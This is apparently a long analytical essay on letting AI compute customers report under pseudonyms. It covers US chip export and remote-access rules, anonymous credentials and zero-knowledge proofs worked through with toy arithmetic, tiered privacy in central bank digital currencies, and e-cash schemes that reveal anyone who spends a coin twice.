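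If a data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the exporter has a warning sign to resolve. According to Jones Day, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use only if it doesn't resolve that warning sign.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, because the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided someone reports the shipments every month. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the American recipient. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents and any additional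 end users.

An earlier rule attached conditions to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case approval of exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The applicant must describe the know-your-customer procedures that the recipient will use to keep barred parties from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A Canadian company with a Canadian parent wouldn't be listed if it used the chips from Canada.

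### How an anonymous credential works

In the simplest kind of company credential, the registrar adds a random number to each fact about the company, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. To reveal one fact, the customer gives a verifier the signed list, the fact and its random number. The verifier hashes the fact and number together and checks that the result is on the list. The random numbers prevent anyone from working out the other facts by hashing guesses. With this method, called selective disclosure, a customer could prove that its ultimate parent is headquartered in France and reveal nothing else.

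But an exporter doesn't need to know that the parent is French, only that it isn't in a listed country. The signed list is also the same each time the customer shows it, so anyone with the registrar's files could recognise whose it is. An anonymous credential avoids both problems:

1. The registrar checks the company's documents and writes the facts as numbers. Suppose 5 stands for the company and 3 for the country of its ultimate parent.
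2. The registrar signs the numbers together. One family of schemes calculates

$$A = \left(g \cdot h_1^{m_1} \cdot h_2^{m_2}\right)^{1/(x+e)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two facts, $x$ is the registrar's private key, $e$ is a random number that goes into the credential, and $g$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are public. In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, with $g = 4$, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, the bracket is $4 \times 2^5 \times 3^3 = 6$. If $x = 4$ and $e = 2$, the exponent is $1/6$, which is 2 modulo 11, and $A = 6^2 = 13$.

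3. The customer stores $A$ and $e$ with its facts. The signature fits because $13^6 = 6$. If the customer changed its country from 3 to 7, the bracket would come to 3 and the signature would no longer fit. (Real schemes let anyone check this with the registrar's public key.)
4. To use the credential, the customer disguises $A$ with fresh random numbers. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on some set of facts, and that one of those facts has the required property.

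Suppose the property is "ultimate parent not in a listed country" and the listed countries are 2, 5 and 7. The customer subtracts each of them from its own country and multiplies the differences:

$$(3-2)(3-5)(3-7) = 8.$$

The product is zero only for a country on the list. To show that it isn't zero, the customer proves that it knows a number that gives 1 modulo 11 when multiplied by the product. Here that number is 7, since $7 \times 8 = 56 = 5 \times 11 + 1$. No such number exists for a customer from a listed country, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

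The real list would contain D:5 and Macau. It would also need a separate entry for Hong Kong, which has its own code in the usual country tables but, as Morrison Foerster notes, counts as part of China under American export controls. The January rule uses a shorter list. Because lists differ, there is reason to sign the customer's country instead of a yes or no, since the customer can then prove whether its country is on any given list without returning to the registrar.

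The customer also has to prove that the company in the credential is the same company in the sealed identity on its report. Otherwise it could borrow an American firm's credential to pass the nationality test and seal a different name.

The proof reveals a little about the customer's identity. Suppose six of the twenty companies able to rent 60,000 chips have parents in listed countries. Passing the test narrows the customer to one of fourteen companies, which reveals about half a bit of the 4.3 bits needed to identify it, while failing narrows it to one of six and reveals 1.7 bits. Several tests together can reveal more. A customer that passed a test against the January list but failed one against the November list would have a parent in one of about fifteen countries, and hardly any company in those countries could pay for such a job.

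### Sanctions lists and repeated checks

The US Entity List is much longer than a list of countries, and it changes more often. A customer could prove that it isn't on the list by using the gaps between entries. The Bureau sorts the company numbers on the list and signs each pair of neighbours together with the date. If the list contains 104, 310 and 577, it signs (104, 310) and (310, 577), and adds a pair at each end. Company 421 then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a pair with today's date and that its own number lies strictly between the two. The checker learns neither the number nor the pair. Company 310 can't prove this, because 310 doesn't lie strictly between any two neighbours.

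The Entity List identifies companies by names, aliases and addresses, not by LEI, so a listed Chinese laboratory would pass this test. Matching names takes judgement, so it has to be done by someone who can see the customer's name. In practice the registrar would compare its few dozen customers with each new edition of the list and sign a dated statement that it found no match. The customer would then prove that it holds such a statement. The checker would therefore depend on the registrar's screening as well as on the proof.

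The date matters because the customer's owners or the law can change after a job begins, so a proof from the first day may not hold on the fortieth. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and then suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. Suppose a customer with two listed shareholders, holding 30% and 25%, starts a ninety-day job on 1 December. If the suspension lapses, the customer becomes restricted in the middle of the job even though its ownership hasn't changed. A credential showing only that the customer is not on the list would miss this, so the registrar would also have to sign the total share held by listed owners.

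Under the November rule, a data centre can also need authorisation after its chips have arrived, if it starts to provide restricted access. This could happen if a Chinese group bought the customer halfway through the job. The registrar therefore needs a way to revoke a credential that is no longer true. It can publish the serial numbers of revoked credentials, and the customer can prove by the gap method that its own isn't among them. Alternatively, it can issue credentials that expire after a week and decline to renew any that are no longer true. With so few customers, weekly renewal seems simpler.

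Computers could repeat the proofs every day at almost no cost, so the delay would come mostly from the registrar's enquiries. But frequent checks could help reveal a company's identity. If the Bureau adds a company to the list and one code stops producing valid proofs the next day, everyone who receives the proofs can guess whose code it was. This is perhaps not a serious injustice to a company that has just become subject to sanctions, but the same thing would happen to an innocent company that missed a renewal on the day of a well-publicised takeover.

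### Company credentials that exist in 2026

Companies can already get digital credentials, but these are meant to identify a company and do little to hide its identity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the LEI system, has a digital version of the LEI called the verifiable LEI, or vLEI. The foundation authorises issuers, which give companies signed credentials containing their LEIs. A company can then give its officers credentials that show their roles, so a bank can check by computer that the person signing a contract is the company's finance director.

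Anyone can look up an LEI, so a customer that shows its vLEI reveals its name. The vLEI would be useful earlier, at enrolment, where it would make it harder to register as somebody else. It doesn't certify where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the registrar would have to establish that separately.

The European Commission proposed a business wallet in November 2025, which companies would use to identify themselves, sign documents and present official attestations across the EU. A trade register could issue an attestation of a company's seat. The EU's wallet for individuals relies mainly on lists of salted hashes like the one described above. The holder can reveal or hide a whole line, but can't prove that a hidden country is missing from a given list of countries. If the business wallet works the same way, the registrar would have to write the answer as a separate line, such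 as "ultimate parent outside D:5 and Macau on 1 December 2026", and issue a new one whenever the list of countries changed.

That would probably be good enough for a first scheme. Showing the same signed list twice ties both occasions to the same customer, but the customer's stable code does that anyway. Someone with the registrar's files could still recognise the list. Anonymous credentials, like group signatures, are therefore worth the trouble when customers don't trust the registrar.

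### Hidden owners and mistaken registrars

A proof shows that the registrar signed a claim, but the claim may be wrong. Banks have struggled for years to find out who owns their clients. American banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a client company, and one person who controls it. If four investors acting together held 24% each, they would own 96% of the company, and the bank would not have to identify any of them as an owner.

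Even the owners named on the form may be nominees, people who hold shares or a board seat for someone else. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the US Treasury's office against financial crime, distinguishes between verifying who a person is and establishing that the person really owns or controls the company. Banks have to verify identity, but they may rely on what the client tells them about ownership and control unless they have reason to doubt it. If a compute registrar worked to the same standard, its signature would make the customer's own claim look like an independent finding.

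"Headquarters" is also ambiguous. A developer might have a holding company in Singapore, its chief executive in California and most of its engineers in Shenzhen. The registrar would have to decide which of these counts, and the proof would contain only the conclusion. An exporter that knew the developer's name could compare that conclusion with news reports and disagree. Hiding the name removes this check, which seems to me the technique's most serious drawback.

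The January rule contains a possible model for choosing registrars, because it already relies on independent laboratories to confirm what a chip can do. Each laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, hold no financial stake in any party to the transaction and earn nothing from the export except its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Similar conditions would suit a registrar, except that its customers would need time to enrol elsewhere before a disqualification took effect. Disqualifying a registrar immediately would invalidate the credentials of all its customers, including some in the middle of a job.

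### What present law would accept

| Duty | Could a proof meet it? |
|---|---|
| Check whether a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed place (November rule) | Probably, if the Bureau accepted the registrar's judgement |
| Keep records of checks on customers' ownership (November rule) | In part: the exporter could keep proofs, but someone must hold the evidence behind them |
| Find out whether a customer is training a model for a restricted company (November rule) | No |
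| Report the parties and their ultimate parents each month (November rule, five countries) | No |
| Keep barred parties from using the chips remotely (January rule) | Probably, with repeated list checks |
| List remote users from eight places (January rule) | No, though other users could prove that they don't belong on the list |

The third duty fails for a different reason from the others, which is that a credential describes the company but not the work it does for clients. Katten and Jones Day explain that the November rule applies to customers who train or supply models for restricted companies. An American contractor with American owners could pass every nationality test and still be working for a client in Shanghai. The customer could sign a declaration about its clients under its code, and the key holder could later identify the customer if the declaration proved false, but nobody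 could verify the declaration by calculation. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, likewise depends on what the chips are used for, and anyone relying on it must file with the Bureau.

Proofs are most promising between a data centre and its chip supplier. The supplier can record the results of the data centre's ownership checks without a list of names, and the data centre has good commercial reasons not to give its client list to a company that also supplies its rivals. The data centre would still identify its customers as usual but would not pass on their names.

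Keeping the name from the data centre itself is much riskier. Exporters must tell recipients to follow the Bureau's know-your-customer guidance, which has long warned companies not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them. A data centre that deliberately arranged not to know its customers might appear to be self-blinding. The payment would also pass through banks that have to know their client. FinCEN has proposed letting banks obtain ownership details from third parties if the client certifies them, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Under that proposal, a central registrar could supply the details, but the bank would still receive names.

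Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the Bureau has considered zero-knowledge proofs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. For most customers, a reliable yes or no would serve that aim. Companies can make this case to the Bureau until the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule may also change for other reasons. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

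## Digital currencies that tie anonymity to the amount spent

A nationality proof hides a customer's name equally well whether the customer rents 800 chips or 60,000. A regulator could instead give more privacy to customers who use less compute. No government is known to have tried this, but several central banks have designed or launched digital currencies that give users more privacy when they spend less.

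A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money that, like a banknote, is a claim on the central bank, whereas money in an ordinary bank account is a claim on a commercial bank. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (Nijsse and Pinto, 2026) cites a recent survey in which 91% of the central banks that responded were exploring a CBDC for the public, for use between banks, or for both. In a 2024 survey it also cites, 41% of respondents chose privacy as the most important feature, more than chose any other.

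But governments don't want to make it easy to launder large sums. One compromise is to keep only small payments private. *eCash 2.0* (2022) points out that this would fit international anti-money-laundering standards, which already require little or no identity checking for occasional cash payments and transfers below a certain amount.

### Vouchers for private payments

The European Central Bank (ECB) tested the idea in 2019 with a small working demonstration. According to The Block's *ECB builds proof-of-concept for anonymous transactions using central bank-backed digital currency*, the participants were the central bank, two intermediaries acting as banks, and an anti-money-laundering authority. Each user had a pseudonym. The ECB's *Exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies* explains that "anonymity vouchers" let users transfer a limited amount anonymously over a set period.

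1. At regular intervals, the anti-money-laundering authority issues vouchers to every user, regardless of the user's balance.
2. A user who wants to pay €40 privately spends 40 vouchers along with the money.
3. Software at the user's intermediary decides which route the payment takes. If there are enough vouchers, the payment skips the authority's checks. The intermediary learns that its customer made a small payment but not who received it.
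4. If there are too few vouchers, the payment goes to the authority, which sees the transaction data and can reject a payment to someone on a banned list.

Suppose Alice has €150 of vouchers, Ledger Insights' example of a daily allowance. (The Block describes a monthly one.) She makes private payments of €60 and €50, which leaves her with €40 of vouchers. If she then pays €70, the authority will see it. Splitting a €1,000 payment wouldn't help her much, because the cap applies to the whole period and everything beyond €150 would still go through the checks. CoinDesk's *'Anonymity Vouchers' Could Bring Limited Privacy to CBDCs* (2019) adds that vouchers expire and users can't transfer them, so Alice can't save them up or buy Bob's.

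The supply of vouchers enforces the limit, so nobody has to record how much Alice has spent. When she runs out, she loses privacy only for later payments. *The Eurosystem's analysis of privacy-enhancing techniques in central bank digital currencies*, a later ECB note on the experiment, says users are protected because their past payments cannot be tracked.

The demonstration did less well at hiding payments from the intermediaries. An intermediary had to look through all of a currency unit's earlier transactions to check that it was genuine. The ECB proposed to shorten this trail and acknowledged that the system needed stronger privacy techniques and a study of whether it could scale. A commentary from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) welcomed the experiment but expected rationed anonymity to displease both privacy advocates, who would see any limit as a step towards total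 surveillance, and the police, who would see any anonymity as helping criminals. Less than a year later, according to Moneyness' *The ECB's digital euro* (2020), the ECB reported that anonymity might have to be "ruled out" because regulations didn't allow it in electronic payments.

### Wallets with different limits

China's e-CNY is the largest CBDC in use, with 3.48 billion payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan by the end of November 2025. Users who provide little identification get a wallet limited to small sums, and they must complete a fuller identity check to get higher limits. The People's Bank of China calls this "managed anonymity". Nijsse and Pinto put the limit for pseudonymous payments at 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. This figure is only a rough guide, because no official list of the limits and documents that applied to each grade of wallet in late 2026 has been found.

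The main criticism is that outsiders can't check the claim. The People's Bank hasn't published how managed anonymity works or who can read the payment data. The bank relies on an internal firewall, which Nijsse and Pinto regard as securing the data, not keeping it private from the bank itself. The bank can also deactivate wallets and reverse offline payments. Even a wallet that needs only a phone number isn't anonymous to the state, because Chinese phone companies register numbers under their owners' real names. In January 2026 the e-CNY began to pay interest like a bank deposit, which weakened the comparison with cash that had justified managed anonymity.

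In a simpler scheme, the Bahamas lets users of its digital currency, the Sand Dollar, make payments under $500, up to $1,500 a month, without a full identity check. But no cryptography hides those payments from the system's operators.

A compute regulator could easily copy either system by collecting every customer's name and forbidding most of its staff to look at the names of smaller customers. That would offer some protection against curious employees, but very little against the regulator's management or a minister who changed the rules.

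### Limits on a hidden balance

*PEReDi* (Kiayias, Kohlweiss and Sarencheh, 2022) is a design for a central bank digital currency (CBDC) in which the limits apply to balances that the authorities can't see, though they can revoke a user's privacy. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Senn, Judmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 designs for digital payment systems. *PEReDi* is the only one it lists with limits on all four of the amounts a user can send, receive, hold and transfer in a single payment.

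Senn and colleagues place it in a family of designs in which users keep their own accounts:

1. Alice's phone stores a record of her balance and of how much she has sent and received in the current period. The system's operators have signed a sealed version of this record, called a commitment.
2. To pay Bob, her phone works out the new record and seals it. It then proves in zero knowledge that the operators signed the old record, that the new one follows correctly from it, and that every figure is within its limit.
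3. The operators check the proof. They also check that nobody has already used the old record, since Alice might otherwise go back to one that showed more money or less spending.
4. They sign the new record and add a reference to the old one to a permanent list of used records.

A commitment hides a number but still allows some arithmetic on it. A common type seals the number $m$ with a random number $r$. In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, it could be

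$$C(m, r) = 2^m \cdot 3^r.$$

Suppose Alice has sent 2 units this month and sealed that total with $r = 2$, which gives 13. She now sends 3 units and seals the payment with $r = 5$, which gives 12. The operators multiply the two sealed values and get $13 \times 12 = 18$. Her new total, 5 units sealed with $r = 7$, also gives 18. The operators now know that the new total is the old one plus the payment, but they don't know any of the three amounts.

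Suppose the monthly limit is 7. Alice has to prove that the amount she has left, $7 - 5 = 2$, isn't negative. Exponents work modulo 11, where $-1$ is the same as 10, so she proves that the amount is between 0 and 7. She writes 2 in three binary digits, 010, seals each digit separately, and proves that each is either 0 or 1. Three binary digits can only express 0 to 7. If she had tried to send 6 units instead of 3, she would have had $-1$ left, which counts as 10 and doesn't fit in three digits. Cryptographers call this a range proof. Real systems use numbers so large that an overdrawn amount can't wrap around and look valid.

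A group of authorities can lift Alice's privacy in two ways, and both need a quorum, through threshold sharing of the key. They can start from a suspicious payment and decrypt the data stored with it to find out who made it. Or they can start from a suspect and find all of that person's payments. *PEReDi* has its own method for this kind of tracing, but a simplified version shows the principle. Suppose Alice's secret is 3, the authorities hold it in shares, and her payments carry the labels

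$$2^{3} = 8, \qquad 2^{3^2} = 6, \qquad 2^{3^3} = 9.$$

With realistically large numbers, the labels look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know Alice's secret, 3. A quorum that recovers the secret can calculate all her past labels and search for the matching payments. In this simplified version, it can also calculate her future labels and trace those payments until she gets a new secret. A rule for compute would need to specify whether an order to trace a customer covers only past activity.

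Nobody has yet shown that these currencies work at scale. *PEReDi* has a formal security argument but, according to Senn and colleagues, no implementation. They consider limits enforced by zero-knowledge proofs difficult to deploy, because the well-established methods are prohibitively slow and the faster ones are too new to have been tested over time. Many efficient proof systems also need a one-time setup with secret numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

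Limits on each user also require preventing people from opening several accounts. *Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-Like Privacy* (2022), which describes a related design, notes that if banks issued the identities, they would have to coordinate to prevent people from registering more than once. Many older electronic cash systems had a narrower aim and revealed only users who spent the same coin twice.

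### Privacy lost between design and launch

Nijsse and Pinto looked at whether such protections reach the public. They reviewed 67 academic papers from 2019 to 2023 and found that 33 never defined privacy. They then examined 20 CBDC projects, using documents from central banks and international bodies, some as recent as 2026. Seven projects had launched, six were pilots, four were proofs of concept and three were still being researched.

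Nijsse and Pinto found ambitious privacy technology mostly in the early projects. Britain and Japan were considering ways to analyse payment data without seeing it, and Switzerland had tested blind signatures, which let a bank sign a digital coin without being able to recognise it later. The launched currencies generally used ordinary encryption and digital signatures, which protect payments from thieves but not from the operator. China and Kazakhstan advertised some anonymity but didn't explain how it worked. Nijsse and Pinto write that none of the six pilots offered anonymity, though their table lists two of the six as unspecified.

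They identify four causes:

- **Regulators need to see payments.** Brazil tested a tool called Anonymous Zether in its Drex pilot. It hid payments well, but the central bank couldn't be sure of getting the full disclosure that it considered a legal requirement.
- **The technology is slow or immature.** Drex handled 150 transactions a second without a privacy layer and fewer than 10 with one called Rayls. Arora, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for CBDC Solutions*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, also found significant costs in speed and complexity, according to Nijsse and Pinto.
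- **Someone has to be accountable.** If no bank can read the payments, a regulator can't hold any bank responsible for monitoring them.
- **Institutions have little reason to insist on privacy.** They bear the cost of failed oversight themselves, in fines and fraud losses, while the cost of weak privacy is spread across the public.

Nijsse and Pinto acknowledge most of their study's limits. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed undisclosed protections and undisclosed surveillance. They checked each other's coding of the papers but didn't measure how often they agreed. They also haven't tested their privacy framework in a working system.

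A bigger problem is that they mostly compare different countries at different stages. China and Russia have launched CBDCs, while Switzerland and Britain are still doing research. Those governments might have made different choices about privacy even if no project had dropped a protection along the way. Brazil is better evidence because a single central bank tried privacy tools and then turned to other subjects in its second phase. The fourth cause is plausible but has the least direct evidence.

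Speed would hardly matter for compute reports, since a regulator might receive only a few dozen a year. Escrow also gives the regulator a way to obtain a name, which Anonymous Zether didn't reliably do. Accountability is still difficult if the provider doesn't know its customer, but less so if it does. The incentives seem different too, because those who would lose privacy are large companies, whose lawyers and lobbyists could defend sealed identities better than the public can defend private payments. Small newcomers would have less influence.

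### The digital euro

The ECB has also moved away from its early design, and the digital euro it described in October 2025, at the end of a two-year preparation phase, has no anonymity vouchers. The central bank would settle online payments under pseudonymous identifiers that it couldn't link to individuals, while the payer's bank would still know who the customer is.

Offline payments would have privacy closer to that of cash. The money would be stored in a tamper-resistant chip in the user's device, and the device alone would have to stop its owner from spending the same money twice. For that reason, the ECB rejected the protected areas inside ordinary processors, but it considered three types of chip secure enough. The ECB hasn't published the cryptographic details.

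The digital euro still needed legislation when Nijsse and Pinto wrote in 2026, with pilots planned for 2027 and a first issue possible in 2029. The European Commission proposed the regulation in June 2023, and no report of its final adoption has been found. Under the Commission's text, neither banks nor central banks would see individual offline payments, but banks would see customers load money onto a device and take it off.

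The online half of this design is closer to pseudonymous compute reporting than the vouchers are. The bank knows its customer, as a cloud provider knows who rents its chips, and the central bank, like the compute regulator, sees only a code. The protection also doesn't depend on the amount spent. But the design is still a plan, so it can't yet count as one that survived until launch.

### Tiers for compute

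The table below is only an illustration of how graded privacy could apply to compute. Its cut-offs come from thresholds in European and American AI laws.

| Illustrative tier | Customer's compute over twelve months, across all clouds | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported | Below $10^{25}$ FLOP | Nothing |
| Pseudonymous | $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP | Reports under a code, with the name in escrow |
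| Named | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Reports with the customer's name |

At 40% utilisation, a customer would reach the pseudonymous tier by running about 800 H100s all year, and the named tier by running about 8,000. The 60,000-chip job would go unreported for five days, then be reported under a code until day 49 and under the customer's name for the remaining 41 days.

Split jobs are a problem here too. A developer that used $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on each of five clouds would go unreported, although its total of $4 \times 10^{25}$ is well inside the pseudonymous tier. Providers could report much smaller jobs under a stable code so that the regulator could add them up, but then the bottom tier would no longer be exempt from reporting.

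Vouchers would avoid this. The registrar could give every company vouchers for $10^{25}$ FLOP a year, and each cloud would collect them as the customer used its chips. A customer that ran out would have to accept pseudonymous reports. But companies are much easier to create than people, so a developer with ten shell companies would collect ten allowances, or $10^{26}$ FLOP in total, unless the registrar discovered that they had the same owner. Even if vouchers couldn't be sold, a company with some to spare could also rent chips and quietly resell the time.

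A hidden total, as in *PEReDi*, would give a similar result without vouchers:

1. The registrar opens one account for each corporate group, with a sealed total of zero.
2. Before a job starts, the customer reserves the compute it expects to use. It proves that its hidden total, including the reservation, is below the limit.
3. The cloud checks the proof against a list of used records that all clouds share, and the customer receives a newly signed total.
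4. When the job ends, the cloud corrects the reservation to match what it metered.

If the limit is $10^{26}$ FLOP and the customer splits the job evenly among three clouds, at $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP each, it can make the first reservation without giving its name. The second would bring its total to $1.24 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the customer can't prove that it is within the limit and has to identify itself before the second cloud starts the job. The regulator can enforce the limit without linking any reports, and it learns of the large run before most of the computing has happened.

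Compute is harder to count than money, though, because providers have to estimate utilisation. The regulator could avoid the estimate by setting the limit in chip-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed. Providers can count these almost exactly from their billing records. Like any rule for cloud providers, the system would miss jobs that developers run on their own chips.

### Small payers and large developers

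Tiers like these would give the most privacy to customers who are of little interest to the regulator, and none to the developers that pseudonymous reporting is mainly meant to protect. A digital currency might have many millions of users, nearly all of whom make small payments, so the ECB's vouchers would have kept ordinary people's daily spending private and exposed a much smaller number of large transfers. Compute oversight, by contrast, concerns a few dozen very large customers. If the regulator copied the vouchers, it would learn the name of every company that trained a leading model.

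A cap on anonymous payments works because customers and police care about different sums. A €20 payment to a clinic can be as sensitive as the purchase of a car, but someone laundering money usually needs to move a lot of it. A limit set between small payments and large transfers protects most of what people want to keep private and still exposes much of what the police want to see. With compute, the customer's interest in secrecy and the regulator's interest in disclosure both grow with the size of the run, so no cut-off can separate them. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP concerns the regulator more than a run of $10^{24}$, and its timing is also a more valuable trade secret.

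People who make small payments are also hard to identify because there are so many of them. Senn and colleagues use an estimate of 110,000 payments a second worldwide. The middle tier for compute might contain only a few dozen companies, and an official could recognise some of them from the site and dates of their jobs.

The largest developers may not need anonymity, since most of them already have to identify themselves to authorities under European or Californian law. Newcomers have a stronger case for it. A tiered system would protect them while they were small and give the regulator the names it is most likely to want. This is a reasonable policy, but much less ambitious than holding every customer's name in escrow.

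A reporting scheme would also have to protect a newcomer that grows. If a company reported under one stable code, crossing the limit would attach its name to all its earlier reports. Vouchers avoid this, because a user who runs out keeps the privacy of earlier payments. A hidden total could give a compute customer the same protection. The customer could use a new code for each project, and the regulator would still learn when its total crossed the limit. The job that took it over the limit would be easy to recognise, but the customer's name could stay hidden on its earlier projects.

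A regulator that wants to protect the largest developers' anonymity too can't use size as the condition for revealing a name. It would need another condition, such as a missed safety notification or a proof of ownership that is no longer valid.

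## Triggers that reveal a customer automatically

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that reveals a customer's identity without anyone deciding the individual case. With a procedural trigger, the law defines an event, such as a missed safety notification, and the key holder must reveal the customer's name when it occurs. With a mathematical trigger, the customer's reports contain fragments of information that reveal nothing until the customer does something specific, such as passing a limit. Anyone who has the fragments can then work out who the customer is.

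Mathematical triggers need no key holder, so there is nobody to bribe or pressure. But they respond only to acts that leave fragments, so they can't reveal a customer when a notification never arrives.

### Coins that identify anyone who spends them twice

An electronic coin is a number that a bank has signed, so its owner can copy it and try to spend the copies in different shops. A shop could check each coin with the bank before accepting it, but that was expensive in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990), an idea presented at a conference in 1988, describes coins that shops can accept without checking with the bank and that identify anyone who spends one twice.

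Each coin contains many pairs of binary strings, and each pair hides the owner's account number. Suppose Alice's account number is 37, or 100101 in binary. She picks a random string, say 010110, and compares it with her account number, writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. This gives 110011, which forms a pair with the random string. Each string looks random by itself, but comparing the two in the same way gives her account number, 100101.

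When Alice pays, the shop randomly picks one string from each pair for her to reveal. If she spends the coin again, the next shop makes its own random choices. If the two shops' choices differ for any pair, the bank receives both strings of that pair and can calculate Alice's account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that all the choices match is about one in a million.

The bank also has to check that the pairs contain Alice's real account number without seeing the strings it signs. Alice prepares twice as many pairs as she needs and sends them to the bank disguised. The bank picks half of them at random, makes Alice open those, and signs the rest unseen. If many pairs were false, the bank would almost certainly catch her.

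Later schemes replace the pairs with one equation. Alice has an account number $u$ and picks a random number $r$ for each coin. The shop sends a challenge $c$, and she answers

$$z = r + c \cdot u \pmod q,$$

where $q$ is a public prime number. Suppose $q = 101$, $u = 37$ and $r = 20$. If the first shop's challenge is 5, Alice answers $20 + 5 \times 37 = 205$, which leaves 3. Someone who sees only this answer can't rule out any account number, because each one fits with some value of $r$. If Alice spends the coin again and the second shop's challenge is 9, she answers $20 + 9 \times 37 = 353$, which leaves 50. The bank can now calculate

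$$u = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{c_1 - c_2} = \frac{3 - 50}{5 - 9} = \frac{47}{4} = 37 \pmod{101}.$$

(Dividing 47 by 4 gives 37 here because $4 \times 37 = 148$, which leaves 47 when divided by 101.) Alice attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show that she used her real account number and the coin's own $r$.

A dishonest shop could help Alice avoid detection if she gave it a copy of her answers to the first shop. Both shops would then deposit identical records. The bank would know that one of them was lying, but it couldn't tell which or identify Alice. Chaum and colleagues prevented this by giving each shop its own fixed set of choices. If clouds accepted such coins, each cloud's challenge would also have to depend on the cloud's name and the job number.

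In the basic scheme, the bank could also frame Alice, since it knows her account number and could invent a second payment. In an improved version, Alice signs a set of hidden secrets when she withdraws the coin. To prove that she cheated, the bank must produce more of these secrets than it saw when it checked the pairs. A company accused of exceeding a compute limit would want the same protection.

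### A fixed number of uses

*Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) extended the method from single coins to a wallet that its owner can use a set number of times. The bank signs one secret number, the seed. The user calculates from it a series of serial numbers that look random to everyone else. With each payment she proves, in zero knowledge, that the serial number comes from the signed seed and that its place in the series is within the limit. If her wallet holds 1,024 coins, the 1,025th payment must repeat an earlier serial number, and her two answers for that number identify her.

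In the simplest version, the bank learns who overspent but not what else she bought. In another version, the customer must deposit an encrypted copy of her seed when she withdraws the wallet, and a repeated payment also lets the bank decrypt it. The bank can then recalculate all her serial numbers and find all her payments. Older schemes could do this only with a trusted third party able to decrypt everyone's payments. Camenisch and colleagues object that users would not be anonymous to such a party. The same objection applies to a key holder in a compute scheme.

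They also point out that the wallet can work as a group signature with a quota. A member can sign a fixed number of messages anonymously, but signing one more exposes all of them. A compute customer could file ten reports a year without its name and lose its anonymity if it filed an eleventh. However, the regulator cares about the amount of compute, which a quota on reports doesn't limit, since ten reports can describe ten small jobs or one enormous project.

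Another scheme from 2006 also limits how much each user can spend with any one merchant, and the limit can differ between merchants. In one version, the user calculates a second serial number from the merchant's name and a counter that can't go above the limit. A regulator could use this to set a lower limit for clouds with weaker identity checks. It would still need an overall limit, because limits for each cloud wouldn't catch a job split across several clouds.

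### What a coin of compute would be

Suppose one coin covers $10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 700,000 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation. The registrar gives each corporate group a wallet of 100 coins a year, and clouds require coins for all compute. The 60,000-chip job uses about two coins a day, so its developer runs out on day 49. To continue, the developer would have to reuse a coin, which would reveal its identity.

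Instead of reusing a coin, a sensible developer would stop, give its name to get more, or look for a cloud that didn't ask for any. Coins reveal a customer only if it cheats with them, so clouds would have to turn away non-exempt customers who had none, and auditors would have to compare the coins each cloud collected with its capacity. A cloud with 100,000 H100s in constant use at 40% utilisation should collect about 1,250 coins a year. If it collected 600, the auditors would want evidence that the other chips were idle or served exempt customers. If a developer used its own hardware, no independent party would collect the coins.

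Offline coins were designed for sellers who cannot check whether a coin has already been spent before accepting it. But a cloud provider negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars can easily check a shared list of used coins and refuse the job if it finds a repeat. This would prevent customers from exceeding the limit, so there would be less need to identify them afterwards.

Coins of this kind also hide which payments come from the same customer, which a compute regulator wants to know. The scheme in *Handcuffing Big Brother* (Jarecki and Shmatikov, 2004) comes closer to what the regulator needs. According to Camenisch and colleagues, it lets users act a set number of times under a linkable but anonymous identity, and one more act reveals who they are. Jarecki and Shmatikov say the sealed records stay private even if the escrow agent is corrupt, and are accurate as long as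 at least one party to the transaction is honest. A developer and a cloud provider that both lied would defeat the accuracy guarantee, which matters when the provider owns a stake in the developer.

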